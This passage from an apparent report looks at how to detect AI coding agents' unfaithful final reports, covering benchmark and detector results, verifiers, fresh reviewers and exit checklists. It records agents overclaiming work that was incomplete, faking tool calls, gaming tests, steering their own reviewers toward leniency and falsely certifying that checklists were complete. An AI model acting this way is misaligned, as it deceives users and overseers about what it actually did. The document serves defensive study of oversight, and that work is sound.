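The check that takes the least compute is comparing the report with what the agent did. OverclaimBench measured coverage by matching lines of text, without a language model. A harness could do the same and attach a list of unopened files to every review. On OverclaimBench's tasks, this would expose all 622 misleading reports using almost no compute.

Other claims take judgment to check. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, then assured the user that the plugin should start normally in the real program, where it hung. A checker has to recognise that the successful test didn't cover the real program.

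Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report, compare each one with the agent's record, and look for the kinds of errors found in the 339 admitted claims. They compared it with GPT-6 Astra given only a short request to find such claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
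|---|---|---|
| Short request | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

The comparison covered 2,356 claims whose accuracy the researchers could determine. FaithDetector's rates imply that it caught about 420 unfaithful claims, missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms. In one false alarm, the agent had reported that an installation command created a file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't checked that it had.

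These figures describe only the detector's accuracy; the researchers determined by hand how common unfaithful reports are. The figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the claims came from the same collection of sessions as the examples that shaped the detector. But even the short request caught most of the unfaithful claims, so a user with access to the record can catch many of them by asking a new model one question.

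Checking a final report depends on having an accurate record of the work. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore save commands and outputs somewhere the agent can't edit, rather than rely on a log the agent writes.

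### Verifiers and fresh reviewers

A verifier can also expose an agent's mistaken beliefs, and a harness can use it to send the agent back to work after a false claim, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the verifier has to test what the user asked for. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had passed 225 tests. It needed a one-command check that the pull request contained the new commit.

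When no verifier exists, a second model can review the work. Greenblatt found this helpful but unreliable. If the working agent started the reviewer itself, its instructions sometimes led to a more lenient review. Reviewers also accepted exaggerated write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. They did better when he named the kind of cheating and told them not to rely on existing descriptions. FaithDetector's advantage over the short request also suggests that specific instructions help, although Yang and colleagues didn't test which part of its design made the difference.

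A reviewer should therefore start with an empty context, get its instructions from the user or the harness, and see the files and the record before the agent's summary. Greenblatt's final setup went further by having a planning agent split the work into smaller tasks, review each result and assign anything missing to a new worker. He reports that this mostly fixed unfinished work, but made everything slower and added bloat. This is one person's experience with two older models, so it gives no success rate or price.

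### Making the agent list what it didn't do

Asking an agent to account for its work is not enough to make its report trustworthy. The OverclaimBench prompts asked agents how they had scoped their reviews, and 80% of the incomplete runs still produced misleading reports. The benchmark had no version without this request, so the request may have helped modestly or not at all. Asking for something more specific, such as a list of every file the agent didn't open, would at least produce an answer that is easy to check against the record.

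Greenblatt also tried exit checklists. A stop hook prevented Opus 4.5 from finishing until it wrote a sentence saying it had thoroughly completed both the task and the checklist. This helped, but the model sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. It also invented deadlines as an excuse to stop, or listed a problem as future work instead of fixing it. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too much time on unproductive steps. He settled on a shorter checklist with separate reviews. Developers still address these problems partly through prompting. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to a model released in November 2026, has sections on turns that end before the work is done and on final reports.

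Required disclosures can also make reports too cautious to be useful. An agent that declares everything unverified never makes a false claim, but the user learns nothing about what works. Yang and colleagues propose testing whether a scoring system catches this by writing three reports on the same finished work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A good system would give all three the same credit for the work and give the accurate one the highest mark for reporting.
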